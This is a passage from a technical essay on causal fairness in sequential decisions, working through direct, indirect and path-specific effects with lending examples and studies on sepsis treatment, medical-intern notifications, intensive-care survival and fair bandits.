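Leaving out Z made the decisions slightly less fair than using it. The counterfactually fair method removed most of the unfairness but reduced the reward by about 15%.

With real patients, the loss is harder to measure. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used data from PowerED, a study of 207 patients that aimed to reduce the misuse of opioid painkillers. Each week, software chose whether a patient would get a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a counsellor. With ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, unfairness was 0.46 for a policy that used ethnicity, 0.17 for one that left it out, 0.18 for the 2025 method and 0.10 for the new method. With sex as the sensitive attribute, the policy that left it out did better than the new method, at 0.06 against 0.09.

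All the policies, including random decisions, earned average rewards between 56.9 and 57.5. The standard deviations across runs were about as large as that range, so these data are of little use for judging how much fairness reduces reward. The unfairness figures also rely on the new method's own estimates of the counterfactual states, which may favour that method.

Because the definition keeps past decisions fixed, a counterfactually fair policy does not correct for their effects. The earlier lender gave z1 one unit more at every score, in an environment that treated the groups alike, until z1 was about 1 point ahead. A z0 borrower with the same past loans would have had the same score if they had belonged to z1, so the two numbers in the pair are equal. A counterfactually fair successor that responds to scores as before (k = 1) would therefore still lend z1 about 1 unit more on average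 in its first round, and that difference would halve in each later round.

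## Can the effect through states be separated from the effect through decisions?

The two effects can be only partly separated. In a single round, ordinary records are enough to separate the lender's own use of group membership from the effect of the groups' different scores, as long as there are no hidden common causes. But a high score makes a loan both worth more and more likely, and data alone are not enough to divide the effect of scores on the reward between these two paths.

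### One effect for each arrow out of Z

In the lender's graph of one round, Z has three outgoing arrows, to the reward, the decision and the state. Each arrow can have its own label. Write V(i, j, k) for the average reward when the reward rule treats the group as i, the policy treats it as j, and its scores are those of group k. Without hidden common causes,

V(i, j, k) = Σ E[R | i, s, a] × P(a | j, s) × P(s | k), summed over all states s and decisions a

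The natural direct effect comes from changing i. Changing j gives the effect through Z → A. With the other two labels at z0, it is

effect through Z → A = Σ E[R | z0, s, a] × (P(a | z1, s) − P(a | z0, s)) × P(s | z0)

The bracket compares how often people in the two groups get each decision when they have the same score. It is zero everywhere if the policy ignores group membership, so the formula measures the policy's own use of group membership. Like the formula for the direct effect, this formula requires overlap between the groups.

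One reward rule with no direct effect is R = A × (1 + S), where S is 1 for a high score and 0 for a low one, and A is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a rejected one. Under this rule, a loan is worth 2 at a high score and 1 at a low score.

| | z0 | z1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a high score | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Approval rate at a low score | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Approval rate at a high score | 0.6 | 0.8 |

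The average reward in z0 is 0.6 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.60. The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| | Scores of z0 | Scores of z1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates of z0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Approval rates of z1 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

The gap is 1.12 − 0.60 = 0.52. If we switch the policy first, decisions account for 0.28 and states for 0.24. If we switch the states first, decisions account for 0.32 and states for 0.20. At either score, the lender's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for z1. The split still depends on the order because an extra approval is worth more at a high score, and z1 has more high scores. This is the same problem as the mediated interaction between the group label and the baseline, except that here the policy interacts with the scores.

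Averaging over the orders gives 0.30 for decisions and 0.22 for states. This average is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it.

These averages also describe the effect of an intervention. Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, studies interventions that replace the information sent along an arrow with random noise. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the lender receives a random group label for each applicant. Approval rates then average 0.3 at low scores and 0.7 at high scores in both groups. Mean rewards become 0.74 and 0.96, so the gap falls by 0.30, to 0.22. If the groups differ in size, the two orders have unequal weights. If z1 made up 90% of the population, the gap would fall by 0.284.

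Adding a direct effect makes three effects, which can be taken in six orders instead of two. If the reward rule gives z1 50% more for the same loan at the same score, the gap grows to 1.08.

| Arrow | Smallest effect over the six orders | Largest effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z → R | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.427 |
| Z → A | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.377 |
| Z → S | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.277 |

The order of switching can change whether the lender's policy or the reward rule appears to contribute more. Switching the reward rule first and the policy last gives 0.30 for the reward rule and 0.48 for the policy, while the reverse order gives 0.56 and 0.28.

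### Could anyone switch a single arrow?

For some arrows, changing the label on that arrow alone describes a possible experiment. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, divide a cause into components, one for each arrow that leaves it. Their main example is a cigarette, which delivers nicotine along with other substances. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances do not affect blood pressure. Nobody in the data receives one component without the other. Even so, a researcher can predict the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes by combining the blood pressures of people who quit with the risk that smokers face at each blood pressure. If such cigarettes go on sale, a trial can test the prediction.

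Robins and colleagues prove that if every arrow has its own component and there are no hidden variables, we can predict the result of any combination of components from data in which they always occur together. This fails when two components affect the same variable. If a lender responds to both an applicant's name and their accent, and the two always go together in the records, nobody can tell from those records how the lender would respond to one without the other.

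For Z → A, the component is whatever shows the lender which group an applicant belongs to, such as a name on a form. Researchers can change it without changing the applicant. Díaz points to audit studies that do this. In one, neonatologists read about a woman in imminent labour, with her race and socioeconomic status assigned at random, and said how likely they were to recommend intensive care. The callback experiment of Bohren and colleagues changed only the name. An audit can therefore check the bracket in the formula for Z → A.

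It is much harder to find a component for Z → S that anyone could change. The scores reflect years of schooling, work and past lending, so changing the name on today's form would not change them. Robins and colleagues require components to have a real meaning, because otherwise nobody could run the experiment that would test the prediction.

An assumption behind nested counterfactuals can fail even when no experiment on the recorded variables would reveal the failure. In a hypothetical study of river blindness, some villagers choose whether to take a drug. Others join a trial that assigns the drug at random and gives them access to a clinic, where they can get a second treatment for side effects. A hidden inclination to accept medical care affects who takes the drug outside the trial and who takes the second treatment inside it. Within either setting, people who take the drug are comparable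 to those who do not. But a nested counterfactual combines drug choices from outside the trial with eyesight from inside it, and the inclination affects both. The usual formula therefore gives a wrong answer, and randomising both trial membership and the drug would not reveal the error.

The same could happen if a borrower's drive affected both who got loans under z0's rules and who profited from them under z1's. Robins and colleagues give bounds on the natural direct effect that hold without this assumption, but the data then do not determine a single value.

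### The recanting witness

Suppose the lender in the example already uses z1's approval rates for everyone. Giving z0 the scores of z1 then adds 0.24 to z0's average reward. Part of this increase comes through Z → S → R, because loans are worth more at high scores, and part through Z → S → A → R, because the lender approves high scorers more often.

To isolate the path through decisions, we would have to show the lender the score each person would have in z1, while the loan paid out according to the score the same person would have in z0. The average reward would be 0.80 + 0.4q, where q is the share of people who would have a high score whichever group they were in. The records show that 40% of z0 and 60% of z1 have high scores. They do not show q, because nobody is observed in both groups, so it could be anything from 0 to 0.4.

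| q | Through S → A → R | Through S → R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (nobody's score would be lower in z1) | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.24 (the two scores are unrelated) | 0.016 | 0.224 |
| 0 (everyone with a high score in z0 would have a low one in z1) | −0.08 | 0.32 |

The data do not even determine whether the lender's response to the new scores helps or hurts z0.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like S a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story, because it must behave as if Z had one value along one path and a different value along another. They prove that, in a graph without hidden common causes, an effect along chosen paths is identified if and only if it involves no such variable. "Identified" means computable from the results of all possible experiments on the recorded variables, so if the effect does involve such a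 variable, even assigning people to groups at random would not make it computable.

The proof uses two models with three equally common types of people. In one model, moving from z0 to z1 raises the score of one type from low to high and lowers the scores of the other two from high to low. In the other model, it lowers the score of one type from high to low and leaves the other two unchanged. In both models, two thirds of people have high scores under z0 and one third under z1. Any experiment therefore gives the same results in both, but the effects along the separate paths can differ.

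A medical example shows when the problem arises. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. No experiment on these variables can show how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

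Avin and colleagues also prove that every identified path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the cause. The three-arrow split is therefore the finest that the data allow for the lender's single round without further assumptions about the equations.

Linear models are an exception. In the earlier linear model, the state gap adds rΔ to the reward gap directly and mkΔ through decisions. Both amounts depend only on average scores, so how each person's two scores are related doesn't matter. We can also separate the two effects by assuming that nobody would have a lower score in z1, which gives the first row of the table. That assumption would be false if, for example, some people in z0 had benefited from a scholarship open only to their group.

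### Twenty-four ways to split four paths

Daniel and colleagues work out the full split for two intermediate variables when the first affects the second, as the score affects the loan in the lender example. There are four paths from Z to the reward, and each path's effect has eight versions, because each of the other three paths can be set to z0 or z1. Choosing one version for each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. Only 24 of these always add up to the total effect, one for each order in which the four paths can be switched from z0 to z1.

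Without further assumptions, data determine only 8 of the 32 effects: four versions of the direct effect and four of the effect through the decision alone. All 24 splits also include the two paths that begin with Z → S, so none can be computed in full. Merging those two paths restores the three-arrow split, with its six orders, and data determine every effect in that split.

For the unidentified effects, Daniel and colleagues use a number from 0 to 1 to represent how closely a person's two possible values of the first intermediate variable are related, and they vary it across that range. They applied this method to data from 1,275 men in the Russian city of Izhevsk to study how heavy drinking affects blood pressure through body mass and through GGT, an enzyme measured in blood. Heavy drinking raised systolic pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg (95% confidence interval 3.89 to 11.37). Of this,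 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg went through GGT alone and 5.07 to 5.25 mmHg went through neither variable. The 24 ways of splitting the effect gave nearly the same results, and varying the unknown relation made little difference.

That is reassuring for this dataset, where interactions were weak and little of the effect went through body mass, but less so for a lender whose approvals depend heavily on scores.

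### What random draws give up

Some methods avoid the unknown relation by replacing a person's own value with a random draw from their group's values. In the most common version, the draw replaces the intermediate variable of interest, here the loan. The lender then approves a random 36% of applicants under z0's distribution of loans, or 64% under z1's, regardless of their scores. With z1's scores, raising the approval rate from 36% to 64% adds (0.64 − 0.36) × 1.6 = 0.448 to the average reward. The other 0.072 comes from z1's higher scores, with the approval rate held at 36%.

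These effects add up to the real gap of 0.52, but only by coincidence. Assigning loans at random lowers the average reward in both groups, because high scorers no longer get more loans than low scorers. In this example, the average falls by 0.096 in each group, so the gap stays the same. If 80% of z1 had high scores, the real gap would be 0.76, but the two effects would add up to 0.792.

A more serious problem is that such an effect can differ from zero even when the intermediate variable transmits no effect for anyone, as Miles (2022) showed in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*. The following lending example is built like a counterexample that Díaz describes. Suppose half of all applicants would gain 10 in income from a loan, and the lender approves half of these, choosing the same people whichever group they are in. The other applicants would gain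 nothing, and the lender approves all of them in z1 and none in z0. Changing someone's group then never changes their income through a loan, but the overall approval rate is 25% in z0 and 75% in z1. If approvals are drawn at random from these rates, ignoring who would gain from a loan, the applicants who would gain are 50 percentage points more likely to get one under z1's rate than under z0's. Because they make up half of all applicants, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5.

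Díaz therefore applies the random draw to the recanting witness instead. *Recanting twins* (Vo, Williams and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea and calls the drawn value a recanting twin. For the path S → A → R, the score the lender sees changes from the applicant's own z0 value to their own z1 value, while the payout depends on the score of a random member of z0. For the path S → R, the lender sees the score of a random member of z1, while the payout depends on the applicant's own score.

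In the lending example, with z1's approval rates for everyone, this gives:

- through S → A → R: (0.64 − 0.56) × 1.4 = 0.112
- through S → R: 0.64 × (1.6 − 1.4) = 0.128

In Vo and colleagues' method, a path's effect is always zero if the path transmits no effect for anyone. The path effects add up to the total once the analyst includes a separate term for intermediate confounding (the score affects both the loan and its payoff). That term is zero in this example. If 80% of z1 had high scores, the path effects would sum to 0.792, and adding the term, −0.032, would give the true gap of 0.76.

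However, the new effects differ from the original ones because they describe a world in which a loan's approval and its payoff depend on the scores of different people. In this example, the original effect through S → A → R cannot exceed 0.08, yet its twin version is 0.112. The original effect through S → R is at least 0.16, yet its twin version is 0.128. So the twin versions are not estimates of the original effects, even when the confounding term is zero.

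### Changing one treatment for a sepsis patient

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate the effect through states from the effect through decisions in another way. They take a past sequence of events and ask what would have followed if one agent had acted differently at one step. Part of the effect of that change goes through the later actions of all the agents, and the rest goes through the state transitions.

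Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI system recommends a treatment, and a clinician can override it. The treatment failed in the sequence they examined. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had about a 0.82 probability of success.

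To find the part that goes through later actions, they keep the original treatment at step 10 but let the clinician and the AI act afterwards as they would have done after the override. The treatment then succeeds with a probability of about 0.374. Giving the patient the new treatment as well raises this to 0.82, so the part through states is 0.446. The general theorem is

total effect = effect through later actions − effect through states of reversing the change

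This has the same form and proof as Pearl's formula. Reversing the change at step 10, while keeping the later actions as they would be after the override, lowers the probability by 0.446. Triantafyllou and colleagues confirmed in a simulated delivery task that the two effects need not add up to the total effect when both are measured forwards.

The patient's condition after step 10 is a recanting witness because it has to reflect the override when we work out what the clinician and the AI would do next, but the original treatment when we work out how the patient would respond. Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this by assuming noise monotonicity, which means that, given the values of its causes, each variable never moves down a chosen ordering as its background noise increases. They also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another.

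For the lender, noise monotonicity means that someone lucky enough to score high in z0 would also score high in z1. This selects the first row of the earlier table, with an effect of 0.08 through decisions and 0.16 directly from scores. The assumption resembles one in recent work on counterfactually fair learning, that people would keep the same rank in either group. Any Markov decision process is compatible with noise monotonicity, so we cannot test it by observing the system. It also requires an ordering, and some variables, such as a choice among treatments, have no natural one. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the sepsis experiments with five other randomly chosen orderings and reached similar conclusions, which suggests that their results don't depend heavily on the ordering but doesn't test the assumption itself.

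The effect through later actions can then be divided between the AI and the clinician. The effects of letting only one of them respond do not add up to the effect of letting both respond. Across 8,728 alternative actions with large total effects, the two differed by as much as 95%. The Shapley value makes the shares add up by averaging what each agent adds over the orders in which the agents begin to respond. It is the only rule that meets all of these conditions: the shares add up to the whole, an agent who adds nothing gets nothing, agents who add the same get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on what that agent adds and never falls when those additions grow. In the sepsis example, the AI gets the larger share.

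The method divides the part through states differently, according to how much knowing what would have happened at each step reduces uncertainty about that part. In the example, it attributes nearly all of that part to the patient's state at step 13. I would be careful with this figure because it measures where the uncertainty comes from, and a step can matter a great deal without being uncertain. In a fully deterministic system, the method cannot divide the effect among states at all.

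The split between states and decisions also depends on whose action is changed. In the delivery task, a language model tells two software agents which objects to collect. Making one agent pick up a green object instead of a pink one had the same total effect as making the language model give that instruction. But the effect of changing the agent's action went partly through states, while the effect of changing the instruction went entirely through later actions, because the language model cannot move objects itself.

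### A cause that acts at every step

The override in the sepsis example happens once and affects later rounds only through its consequences, but group membership can directly affect every reward, decision and transition. Splitting the effect of group membership therefore requires a direct part for each round, and "through decisions" can mean two things.

We apply the rule of Triantafyllou and colleagues to the single round of lending, assuming noise monotonicity. If the lender gives each z0 applicant the decision they would have received in z1, based on the score they would have had there, the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.96. Decisions then account for 0.36 of the gap, compared with 0.28 when we switch only Z → A. The extra 0.08 is the lender's ordinary response to higher scores. The rule would still assign that 0.08 to a lender that ignored group membership and used z1's approval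 rates for everyone, whereas the three-arrow split would assign that lender nothing.

Neither method, applied to one round, shows how the scores became unequal. Here are two histories that lead to the same second round:

- In History 1, half of each group starts with a high score, and the lender uses the approval rates given earlier. It approves 40% of z0 and 60% of z1. Everyone approved then has a high score in the second round, and everyone rejected has a low one.
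- In History 2, loans do not affect later scores, but the transition rule gives high scores to 40% of z0 and 60% of z1.

The second-round gap is 0.52 in both. The table starts with z0's average reward, then switches the policy to its z1 version, and then does the same for the transition rule.

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy switched in the second round only | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Policy switched in both rounds | 0.52 | 0.28 |
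| Transition rule switched as well | 0 more | 0.24 more |

In History 1, the lender's use of group membership produces the whole gap, although a split of the second round alone assigns 0.24 of it to states.

The same method works over any number of rounds. The initial state, the transition rule, the policy and the reward rule each get a separate label, which stays fixed throughout. Every switch changes only arrows that leave Z, and no variable receives two labels directly, so the result of Robins and colleagues makes all sixteen combinations computable if there are no hidden common causes and the records have enough overlap. This separates what Deng and colleagues describe as coupled, but only in the sense that the policy's use of group membership and the environment's use of it can be switched separately. The method still assigns no share of the gap to neutral responses, even when they widen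 it.

Each of the four switches now covers a whole set of arrows, but their order can still matter, so there are again up to 24 splits. In History 1, the order makes no difference because only the policy uses group membership. If the transition rule also favoured z1, extra loans could be worth more to people whose scores the rule had already raised, and the analyst would again have to choose an order or average over the possible orders.

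Overlap is also harder to achieve over long periods. If people in z0 were approved at z1's rates, they might reach scores that few of them have now. The prediction for the whole group would then depend on those few, and an error in estimating how their scores change would carry into every later round.

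## What do other splits of a long-run effect mean by "direct"?

Deng and colleagues attribute the direct effect to the environment, because it measures how the reward rule treats the two groups at the same scores and loans. Other methods use "direct" for the lender's part, or for any path that bypasses some recorded variable. Two analysts studying the same lender can therefore both report a large direct effect but attribute it to different parties.

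### A direct effect of the policy

Lear and Zhang split a gap in what they call qualification gain. A qualification is whatever makes someone suited to a positive decision, such as a credit score, and the gain is the change in it between rounds. The gain can be any function of the old and new scores as long as gains add up, so that going from 4 to 6 and then to 7 counts the same as going straight from 4 to 7. They measure long-run unfairness as z1's expected total gain minus z0's.

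For each group, they compare three versions of events:

1. The lender follows its actual policy.
2. Scores evolve as they do under the actual policy, but each round's gain is what people would have gained without a loan in that round.
3. The lender never lends to anyone.

The second version serves only to separate two effects, and no lender could bring it about, since people's scores would have to follow one course and their gains another. The difference between the first and second versions is the policy's direct impact on a group, and the difference between the second and third is its delayed impact. Lear and Zhang attribute to the environment any gain that remains without lending. Subtracting each of z0's three parts from the matching part of z1's gives the direct, indirect and spurious policy effects.

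Suppose a score of 5 or more rises by 1 each round without help, a lower score stays where it is, and a loan adds 2 in either case. Group z1 starts at 5 and gets a loan in both of two rounds, so its score goes from 5 to 8 to 11. Group z0 starts at 4 and gets a loan only in the first round, so its score goes from 4 to 6 to 7. If the gain is simply the change in score, the three versions give:

| | Gain in z1 | Gain in z0 | Gap |
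|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Actual scores, gains as if without loans | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No lending | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The direct policy effect is 3 − 1 = 2, which is the value of z1's extra loan. The indirect policy effect is 1 − 2 = −1. It is negative because the first loan lifted z0 over the 5-point line, after which its score rises by itself, while z1 was already above the line. The spurious policy effect is 2 and comes from z1's head start.

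If the reward is the gain in score, Deng and colleagues' method gives a direct effect of zero in both rounds, because the environment's rules do not depend on group membership. The whole gap of 3 is therefore indirect.

"Spurious" has also changed its meaning, from a gap due to common causes to any gap that would arise if the lender did nothing, including one that group membership causes. For example, the gap produced by a transition rule that raised z1's scores faster would count as spurious.

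The preprint's definitions of the direct and indirect policy effects need correcting before use, because each has s+, Lear and Zhang's symbol for the advantaged group, in a term that should have s−. As printed, the direct effect equals the whole gap and the indirect effect cancels the spurious one, so the example would give direct, indirect and spurious effects of 3, −2 and 2 instead of 2, −1 and 2. Both sets add up to 3, so checking the total would not reveal the error. Lear and Zhang's separate split for each group confirms that s− is right.

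### What the policy's direct effect includes

Lear and Zhang prove that the direct impact is a sum over all the states that people pass through. Each term multiplies the chance of a loan in a state by the amount a loan adds to the gain there. "Direct" therefore includes delayed effects. If a refusal in the first round keeps someone's score low, and the low score leads to another refusal in the second round, the loss from the second refusal is part of the direct impact. Deng and colleagues would count that loss as indirect, since it runs through the state.

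The amount a loan adds depends on the environment, so the direct effect of the policy does too. In the earlier market-stall example, where customers avoid stalls run by z0, nobody earns anything without a loan. If the gain is measured in earnings, the entire gap of 0.8 is therefore a direct effect of the policy. The method of Deng and colleagues, with z1 as the baseline group, also classifies the entire 0.8 as direct, but as an effect of the reward rule. An analyst using the first method would blame the lender and one using the second would blame the customers, although the gap exists only because of both the lender's policy and the customers' behavior.

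Counting gains also leaves out any gap the groups start with. In the three worlds of the linear model, the score gap never changes, so neither group gains on the other and Lear and Zhang's measure is zero, although the well-being gap is 10. They offer an extension that adds an imaginary earlier round in which both groups have the same scores, so that the move from equal scores to the actual ones counts as a gain. This adds z1's 2-point lead to the measure in Worlds A and C, but nothing in World B, where the lender's favouritism affects income but not scores.

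### Equal chances at equal benefit

Lear and Zhang relate their direct effect to benefit fairness, a standard from Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023). The benefit of a decision is the average improvement it brings to people with the same recorded traits. A policy satisfies benefit fairness if people with the same benefit have the same chance of a positive decision, whatever their group.

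In Plečko and Bareinboim's example, doctors choose which cancer patients get surgery. Illness severity runs from 0 to 1, and surgery raises the chance of surviving two years by a third of the patient's severity, for men and women alike. The doctors operate on everyone with a severity above 0.5. The men tend to be more severely ill, so 75% of them get surgery, compared with 25% of the women.

This policy satisfies benefit fairness, because two patients who would benefit equally get the same decision. But under the example's formulas, surgery raises men's average survival by 7/36 (19.4 percentage points) and women's by 2/36 (5.6 points). The difference, 5/36 (13.9 points), is the direct policy effect in Lear and Zhang's terms.

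Lear and Zhang show that benefit fairness makes the direct effect zero if the benefits available in the states people pass through have the same distribution in both groups. When those distributions differ, as they do for the surgery patients, a policy generally can't achieve both benefit fairness and a direct effect of zero.

Benefit fairness also takes the benefits as given. In the market-stall example, a loan is worth 1 to someone in z1 and 0 to someone in z0, so a lender could give every loan to z1 and still satisfy the standard. To address this problem, Plečko and Bareinboim split the difference in benefits between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts, and propose a stricter standard that removes the parts the decision-maker considers discriminatory.

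As another solution, Lear and Zhang suggest designing the gain function so that benefits do not depend on group membership. For the market stalls, this could mean measuring how many people have a stall instead of how much they earn. Fairness over time and fairness in each round would then be easier to reconcile, but the measure would miss the customers' prejudice.

### Simulated lenders and the two policy effects

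Lear and Zhang trained lenders in a simulator where a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by one level and a default lowers it by one. Random drift can also move anyone's score by one level, with or without a loan. In two of the three settings, z0 starts with lower scores, and the repayment rates come from real datasets, Home Credit in one and Lending Club in the other. In the third, the groups start equal, but z0's scores are more likely to drift down and z1's to drift up.

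One of Lear and Zhang's methods, PPO-C, maximises profit minus a penalty for the gap in qualification gain. The other, PPO-Cb, adds a penalty when applicants from different groups have similar benefits but different chances of approval. Lear and Zhang compared these methods with three baselines. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, maximised profit alone. A-PPO added a penalty for unequal opportunity, and F-PPO-L penalised differences between the groups' score distributions.

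PPO-C and PPO-Cb had smaller gaps in qualification gain than the baselines, as expected, since no baseline had that gap in its objective. PPO-C earned profits close to those of the baselines. PPO-Cb tended to earn less, but still made a respectable profit in the second setting, where A-PPO did poorly.

During training, the direct policy effect fell more than the indirect one, especially under PPO-Cb. Lear and Zhang conclude that training reduces a policy's instantaneous impact more effectively than its delayed impact.

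The simulator's design may partly explain this result. Its drift does not depend on a person's score. If the gain were just the change in score, people would therefore gain the same amount on average without a loan, whatever scores their earlier loans had left them with. The second and third versions of events would then give the same total, and the delayed impact would be zero, except for people at the top or bottom of the scale. A delayed impact arises only because Lear and Zhang's gain function uses the cubes of the scores, which makes a step from 8 to 9 count about 11 times as much as a step from 2 to 3. If a good score brought other advantages, such as cheaper credit elsewhere, there might be more delayed impact for training to change.

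### Notifications for medical interns

Ge and colleagues study the effect of a treatment policy without comparing groups. They compare two policies over an unlimited number of rounds. Triantafyllou and colleagues also start from decisions, but they change a single past action.

Their data come from a six-month study of 1,565 medical interns. Each day, an app sent an intern a notification with probability 0.75, for example a reminder to take a break. It also recorded the intern's mood, step count and hours of sleep. Steps and sleep are the mediators (the intermediate variables of interest), and the state is the previous day's mood. Ge and colleagues split the effect of this policy on average mood, compared with sending nothing, into four parts:

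- the immediate direct effect, which is the effect of today's notification on today's mood by any route except today's steps and sleep
- the immediate mediated effect, which runs through today's steps and sleep
- the delayed direct effect, which is the effect of earlier notifications through later moods, but not through the steps and sleep of those earlier days
- the delayed mediated effect, which runs through the steps and sleep of earlier days.

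The parts are computed by starting with the notification policy everywhere and replacing it with no notifications in one part at a time, in the order listed. As with the arrows out of Z, another order could give different parts.

Deng and colleagues count any effect that runs through the state as indirect, so by their definition a direct effect cannot be delayed. Ge and colleagues use "direct" to mean only that an effect bypasses steps and sleep.

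The 2023 estimates are below, with standard errors in brackets. The second row is for a policy that sends or withholds a notification depending on the intern's mood.

| Policy | Immediate direct | Immediate mediated | Delayed direct | Delayed mediated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own | −0.007 (0.007) | −0.000 (0.001) | −0.085 (0.034) | −0.008 (0.004) | −0.100 (0.041) |
| Depends on mood | 0.018 (0.006) | −0.001 (0.001) | 0.077 (0.030) | −0.005 (0.005) | 0.090 (0.037) |

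The study's own policy made moods slightly worse. An earlier analysis of the same study had found that notifications lower the mood of people who already feel good, and most of the records are of people in that state. Only the two delayed effects were statistically significant, and together they make up 93% of the total.

Notifications may still have had immediate effects. The state is yesterday's mood, so an earlier notification can affect today's mood only if it changed someone's mood at the time. These immediate effects may be too small to detect on a single day but still build up, or they may differ between moods and partly cancel out.

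The immediate direct effect is also significant under the mood-dependent policy. Ge and colleagues estimated that policy from the same study, so its total of 0.090 may look better than it would with new participants.

In their simulations, standard methods that treat every day as a separate experiment gave biased estimates of the immediate effects when the treatment changed later states, but worked when the states were independent of earlier treatment. This is why the delayed parts need to be handled separately.

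### When the outcome is a decision

In *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022), the outcome is a decision, such as whether someone gets a loan in the fifth round. The direct path to that outcome is the arrow Z → A, so the direct effect is the lender's use of group membership in that round. The paper's short-term constraint limits this effect, along with any effect through traits that the lender cannot justify using. Its long-term constraint limits the effect that begins with the groups' different starting scores and runs through all the later loans and scores to the last decision.

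In their formula for the long-term effect, only the starting scores change from z0's to z1's, while every decision still treats the applicant as z0. The score is therefore not a recanting witness, and ordinary records are enough to compute the effect if there are no hidden common causes. But the formula omits a path that matters for blame. If the lender favours z1 in the first round and the extra loans raise z1's later scores, that increase counts in neither the long-term effect nor the last round's short-term effect. Only the short-term constraint on the first round limits it.

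In Hu and Zhang's 2022 simulation of five rounds of lending, the short-term and long-term effects changed separately. A lender trained for equality of opportunity kept its short-term effect at or below 0.02, but its long-term effect grew from 0.08 in the first round to 0.35 in the fifth. When a lender was constrained on both effects, its long-term effect fell from 0.04 to 0.002, but its accuracy also fell, from 0.80 to 0.69. An unconstrained lender's accuracy stayed at about 0.9.

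The simulation also adds 1.0 to one group's finances every round and 0.2 to the other's. Hu and Zhang's graph leaves out this direct effect of Z on the next state, so the long-term effect they measured probably combines the starting gap with a lasting bias in the environment.

The later paper *Long-Term Fair Decision Making Through Deep Generative Models* (Hu, Wu and Zhang, 2024) measures long-term unfairness as the distance between the two groups' distributions after many rounds. According to Lear and Zhang, that work showed that forbidding any direct effect of group membership on decisions can hinder long-term fairness. The linear model gave the same result for groups that start equal under a reward rule that favours z1.

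### Constraints that hold on average over many rounds

Chen, Tian and Quinn, in *A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), apply direct, indirect and spurious effects to a simpler kind of repeated decision. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees some facts about each case, chooses one of several options and observes the reward. The choice does not change later cases, as it can in a Markov decision process. "Long-term" therefore means a running total over many rounds, and the model leaves out a lender's effect on its borrowers' future scores.

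Effects of this kind go back to Zhang and Bareinboim (2018). As *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) presents them, they resemble Pearl's natural effects but are averaged only over people who actually belong to a chosen group.

The choice of intermediate variables therefore determines which party produces the direct effect. If the lender's decision is one of those variables, as in Deng and colleagues' split, the direct effect comes from the reward rule. Otherwise, the direct effect also includes the lender's own use of group membership.

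Chen and colleagues give a method for a learner that does not know the fairness constraints in advance and may break them. They prove that its total violation and the total reward it loses while learning both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the averages per round approach zero. For example, if the total violation equalled the square root of the number of rounds, it would be 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million. The average would fall from 0.01 to 0.001, but people who applied early could still have faced violations much larger than these averages.

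### Survival after intensive care

Time can also enter a split through the outcome alone. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) splits the difference between two groups' chances of surviving to each time after a single starting point. The setting has no repeated decisions, and the intermediate variables keep their starting values.

Plečko applied the method to 249,958 intensive-care admissions in Australia, of which 10,436 were of Indigenous patients. For about three weeks after admission, the survival gap in favour of non-Indigenous patients grew. It then shrank, and after 80 days it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Behind the small gap were three larger effects:

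- The indirect effect, through diagnosis and severity of illness on admission, lowered Indigenous patients' survival. It reached almost 3 percentage points by day 50 and kept growing until day 180.
- The spurious effect raised their survival, probably because they were younger on average when admitted.
- The direct effect also raised their survival, and it levelled off after about 50 days.

These are large effects for patients whose overall death rate was below 10%. An analyst who looked only at the gap after six months would have missed them.

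The direct effect here covers every route that bypasses the clinical variables recorded on admission. These routes could include treatment in hospital, care after discharge, or aspects of illness missing from the records, so the effect does not identify who in particular is responsible. The data also include only admitted patients. If hospitals admit Indigenous patients at a different level of illness, and the records capture that level imperfectly, part of the direct effect may reflect admission practices.

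The direct effect also depends on the outcome. For readmission to intensive care, it was unfavorable to Indigenous patients, though the estimates were too uncertain to draw a firm conclusion. That analysis needs a further assumption about how the risks of death and readmission are related, because patients who die can't be readmitted.

### Gaps among people the lender rejected

Every split requires comparing outcomes, but a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that using only approved applicants does not solve this problem for equality of opportunity. Both groups' approval rates are 100% among approved applicants, so the measured gap is always zero.

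Another solution is to predict the missing outcomes. For the gap in the share of people able to repay, the measured gap is then

true gap + (r1 × e1 − r0 × e0)

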